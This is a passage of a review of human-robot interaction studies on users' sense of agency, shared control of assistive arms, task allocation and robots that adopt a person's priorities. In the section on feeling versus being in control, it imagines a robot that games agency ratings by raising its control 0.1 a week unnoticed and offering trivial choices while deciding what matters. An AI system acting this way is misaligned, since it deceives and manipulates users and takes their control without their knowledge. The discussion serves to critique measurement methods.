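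In the second part, participants set α themselves with a dial while they grasped a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. In 54 per cent of the 192 attempts, the average setting was about 0.5, where the dial started. Another 20 per cent of attempts averaged around 1 (full help), and 5 per cent averaged around 0 (no help). In two thirds of attempts, the participant didn't change the setting along the way. Many people probably left the dial where they found it, so the results are weak evidence about the ideal amount of help. Still, full help was about four times as common as none, although the researchers had told participants that speed did not matter and full help had clearly lowered their sense of agency.

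### Measuring the sense of agency

A questionnaire like this one records a *judgement* of agency, which is what people conclude when asked. Psychologists also try to measure the more immediate *feeling* of agency through *intentional binding*, people's tendency to perceive the time between their voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was.

In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the delay. If the actual delay is 400 milliseconds, and someone estimates 390 when a machine simulates the keypress but 320 when they press the key themselves, the binding effect is the difference, 70 milliseconds. If the effect shrinks to 30 milliseconds when a robot takes part, the researchers conclude that the robot has weakened the feeling of agency. In other versions, the participant watches a clock hand and reports where it stood at the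 keypress and at the tone.

People can't easily fake binding to please the experimenter. But measuring it requires a distinct action and a distinct effect, so it works better for pressing a button that closes a gripper than for steering for half a minute. It also captures only a moment, and can't show whether a person endorses what the arm is doing or feels responsible for the result. Researchers can ask about both in a questionnaire, and about arrangements that last for weeks, but the answers depend on the wording and on what people expect of robots.

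In a review of the field published in 2026, Glawe and colleagues found five studies that measured binding with robots. The studies used different procedures, and two used the estimated delay itself as the measure, without subtracting a baseline. In those two, someone who underestimates every delay would seem to have a strong sense of agency.

Neither method works while someone is clearing a table, so Collier and colleagues suggest instead using the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement, which a robot can calculate as it moves. In their data, smaller angles went with higher ratings. The idea comes from the *comparator model*, a theory that people feel agency when the outcome of an action matches what they expected. However, the angle also shrinks when a person gives up and pushes the joystick in the direction the arm is already moving. A robot that tried to keep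 the angle small could do so by following the person's commands or by resisting them until she gave up.

### Who programs the robot

People may also feel differently about a robot that acts alone depending on who decided what it does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, 18 of them women, about four ways of controlling the same household robot. Participants watched a video of the robot, read a description of each arrangement and answered six questions about how much control, responsibility and free will they would have. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

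| Arrangement | Who controls the program or the movements | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers the robot remotely | User | 3.4 |
| The user teaches the robot, which then acts alone | User | 2.5 |
| The robot acts alone as its maker programmed it | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers the robot remotely | Operator | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

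Involving a third party lowered the predicted rating by 2 points, while letting a user-controlled robot act alone lowered it by only 0.9. Once a third party was involved, it hardly mattered whether a program or a person moved the robot. These results support Kim and colleagues' view that giving a robot more autonomy need not reduce the user's autonomy by the same amount. A user can still feel that a robot's actions are partly her own when it follows instructions she gave it earlier.

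However, only the description of the user-taught robot included the option to take over with a controller if users disliked what it did, so some of the difference may come from being able to overrule the robot rather than from having taught it. The user-taught robot's rating of 2.5 is also below the midpoint of the scale, so people expected to lose a good deal of their sense of agency even with this robot.

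Participants then ranked the four arrangements for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two robots that act alone. For feeding the dog or playing board games with an ill mother, they most often ranked steering the robot themselves first, but they disagreed about what came next. Some preferred a hired operator to a robot they had taught because they wanted a human involved. One thought this would make the mother less lonely. About one in five participants distrusted operators, and all of them ranked the robot they had taught higher.

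Survey respondents overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves when the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, and they ranked the manufacturer's robot last. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. They also wanted more involvement when a robot was helping than when a person was. A mistake in these tasks could do serious harm, so a designer also has the most reason here to let a robot refuse or override an order. However, all the respondents were imagining the robot, and some worried that they would steer it badly.

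### When people hand over control

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, expected workers to want at least some control and found that they preferred to give it up. Their 24 participants each worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble Lego kits. In one session the participant assigned every task, in another they chose only their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in another the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the work. The average times, in seconds, were:

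| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, less willing if they shared the assigning with it, and least willing if they had to assign all the tasks themselves. Both drops in willingness were significant. One person called planning for three workers "a headache". A few disagreed, including one who wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others wanted the robot to assign the work but let people change it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

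Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, which goes further than their evidence supports. The participants were students and young professionals whose jobs were not at risk, and each took part in a single 90-minute session. Their only stake in the plan was finishing quickly, and the robot's software was much better at planning than they were. Letting a robot calculate how to reach a goal one accepts is quite different from letting it choose the goal. When a human co-leader took the robot's place, with the same software secretly producing the schedules, people's ratings depended much less on who assigned the work. The robot may have gained more from having authority because people initially expected less of it.

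People who need a robot for daily tasks have the most at stake. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding arm with ten people with mobility impairments, and eight more watched videos of it online. In the least autonomous version, the person chose how the fork picked up each piece of fruit, when it approached the mouth and at what angle. Other versions each automated one of these three decisions, and in some trials the researchers deliberately made the arm err.

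Ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, including on control over the meal and willingness to use the robot daily. With only ten participants, this can't show that they were indifferent. Average ratings tended to be higher for the version that asked for every decision, even though participants thought it took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier. The six participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on questions about control and effort than the other four, but they did so for every version, so this doesn't show that they wanted the robot to decide more.

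In their comments, one person wanted to give a single command and control the robot's speed, but have it do everything else. Another preferred the robot to act alone and ask him what to do only if it failed to pick up the food. Several valued the arm because it would free them from depending on another person at mealtimes. One said he sometimes wanted to eat quietly with nobody around. If the robot controlled the fork, he would regain control of the meal from a carer.

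None of the versions required people to steer the arm by hand, which can take 45 minutes for one piece of fruit. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. But people sometimes accept much more work to keep control. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or fully automatically. The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

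### Robots that adopt a person's priorities

A person may hand over a decision more readily to a robot whose priorities match their own. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested this with 12 engineering students who searched a simulated town for armed attackers. At each of 40 sites, a software agent advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first, which protected a soldier's health but took time. Each student searched three times, with a different agent each time. The first agent assumed that the student weighed health against time as it did. The second learned the student's weights from their choices, but used them only to predict the student's behaviour and assess its own performance. The third learned the weights and adopted them as its own.

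Students trusted the third agent most and followed its advice most often. Once stable differences between students are set aside, the choice of agent accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation in trust after each search. The comparison with the second agent is the most relevant to models of people. Both agents learned what the student cared about, but students trusted the third agent, which acted on it, significantly more than the second, which used it only for prediction.

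In the human model that all three agents used, trust leads directly to compliance. If t is a person's trust, between 0 and 1, and q is the probability that they would choose the recommended action on their own, they follow the advice with probability

t + (1 − t)q.

Someone who would send in the armoured robot 30 per cent of the time unprompted would do so 44 per cent of the time when advised to by an agent they trust at 0.2, and 86 per cent of the time if they trust it at 0.8. Trust therefore gives the agent considerable influence, but it isn't evidence that the advice is good. A student who cared too little about the soldier's safety would presumably trust an agent that shared this fault.

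A larger follow-up suggests that the benefit of adapting to each person depends on how badly the robot would otherwise guess their values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 participants in total. When the agent started with weights typical of earlier participants, adapting to each person did not seem to improve trust or performance. When it started without this information, adapting raised trust and people thought the team did better, although the team's measured performance stayed the same. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports simulations in which whether the robot shared the person's values mattered for trust when the task's overall risk was high. This fits the household survey, where people were least willing to leave risky tasks to someone else's program.

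### The wider evidence

Glawe and colleagues selected their 22 studies from 728 records in five databases. They sorted the influences on people's autonomy and sense of agency into five groups, and the results within each group are mixed:

| Group | A favourable result | A less favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to robots | Chinese hospitality and tourism staff whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy | In two experiments, people felt less agency doing a task with a robot than alone |
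| Communication | Pedestrians felt more agency when a delivery robot displayed its own predicted path | They felt less when it displayed the path it predicted for them |
| Adaptiveness | Workers reported more autonomy when a robot helped only as needed than when it helped constantly or not at all | Highly interactive support from a teaching robot did not increase adults' autonomy |
| Human-likeness | People felt more agency with a human-like robot than with a simple motor | It made no difference whether a human or a robot gave instructions |
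| Individual differences | Help as needed suited women and older workers | Younger workers reported more autonomy without help |

The pedestrians felt pressure to follow the path that the delivery robot predicted and displayed for them, even though nobody had told them to. A robot arm that showed the woman which bottle it expected her to choose might affect her in the same way.

The review gives little basis for general advice. Of its 22 studies, four did not define the experience they measured, four used a single question of their own, and only two used the same questionnaire. Glawe and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' quality, and the studies were too different to combine statistically. They also excluded robots that need a human operator, which leaves out much of the work on shared control. Their search ended in spring 2024.

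Most of the experiments were also short and took place in laboratories. Over time, people may come to resent a robot that was initially a relief, or stop noticing help that initially bothered them. Interviews with dementia-care staff about robotic pets were among the few sources on longer use. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, 2025) describes a rare field test since then, in which one man fed himself ten meals at home over five days. The study found that unexpected problems were inevitable, and that users could overcome them because they could change how much the robot did by itself. Five days with one person is far too little evidence to show whether someone's confidence in their own judgement grows or fades.

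### Feeling in control and being in control

In Collier and colleagues' experiment, participants' sense of agency matched their actual control fairly well. A higher α gave their commands less influence, and they noticed. But the comparator model implies that a person can feel in control whenever the arm does what she expects, whatever caused the movement. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which automation raised the sense of agency. In one, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted.

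A robot that aimed for high ratings could exploit this. In Collier and colleagues' test, most people failed to notice a difference of 0.1 in α between consecutive attempts. A robot that raised its share by 0.1 each week would go from no help to full control in ten weeks, and its user might not notice any single step. It could also ask her about things that don't matter, such as which cup to move first, while it decided which bottles she could have. People in Nakahashi and Yamada's maze felt they had more initiative with guidance they may not have recognized. Nikolaidis and colleagues' adaptive robot kept its users' trust fairly high while getting most of them to give up their choice.

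Relying only on the sense of agency could lead to the opposite error. A designer might reject a feeding arm because its user doesn't feel that she is moving the fork, even though the arm lets her decide when, what and with whom she eats.

Researchers can test actual control separately by checking what happens when a person wants something the robot does not expect. For example, they could ask participants to change targets halfway through a movement, then measure how often the arm reaches the new target and how much time and effort it takes. The robot in Collier and colleagues' study always had the right goal, so the study could not show how hard it would have been for a person to reach a different goal from the robot's.

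*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its 25 participants used an arm that guessed which object they wanted. The researchers had assigned the object, so they knew whether the guess was right. In some trials, participants saw the arm's guess on a screen or heard it spoken. All four versions of this feedback significantly increased the share of time the guess was right, and the guess changed less often. Most participants preferred assistance with feedback. Only 4 to 8 per cent chose steering without assistance as their favourite, and another 4 to 8 per cent chose assistance without feedback.

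Their trust did not improve as much. It rose significantly in only one of eight comparisons with the silent arm, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, when the screen just marked the guessed object on a cluttered table. Measuring trust alone would have missed most of the benefit.
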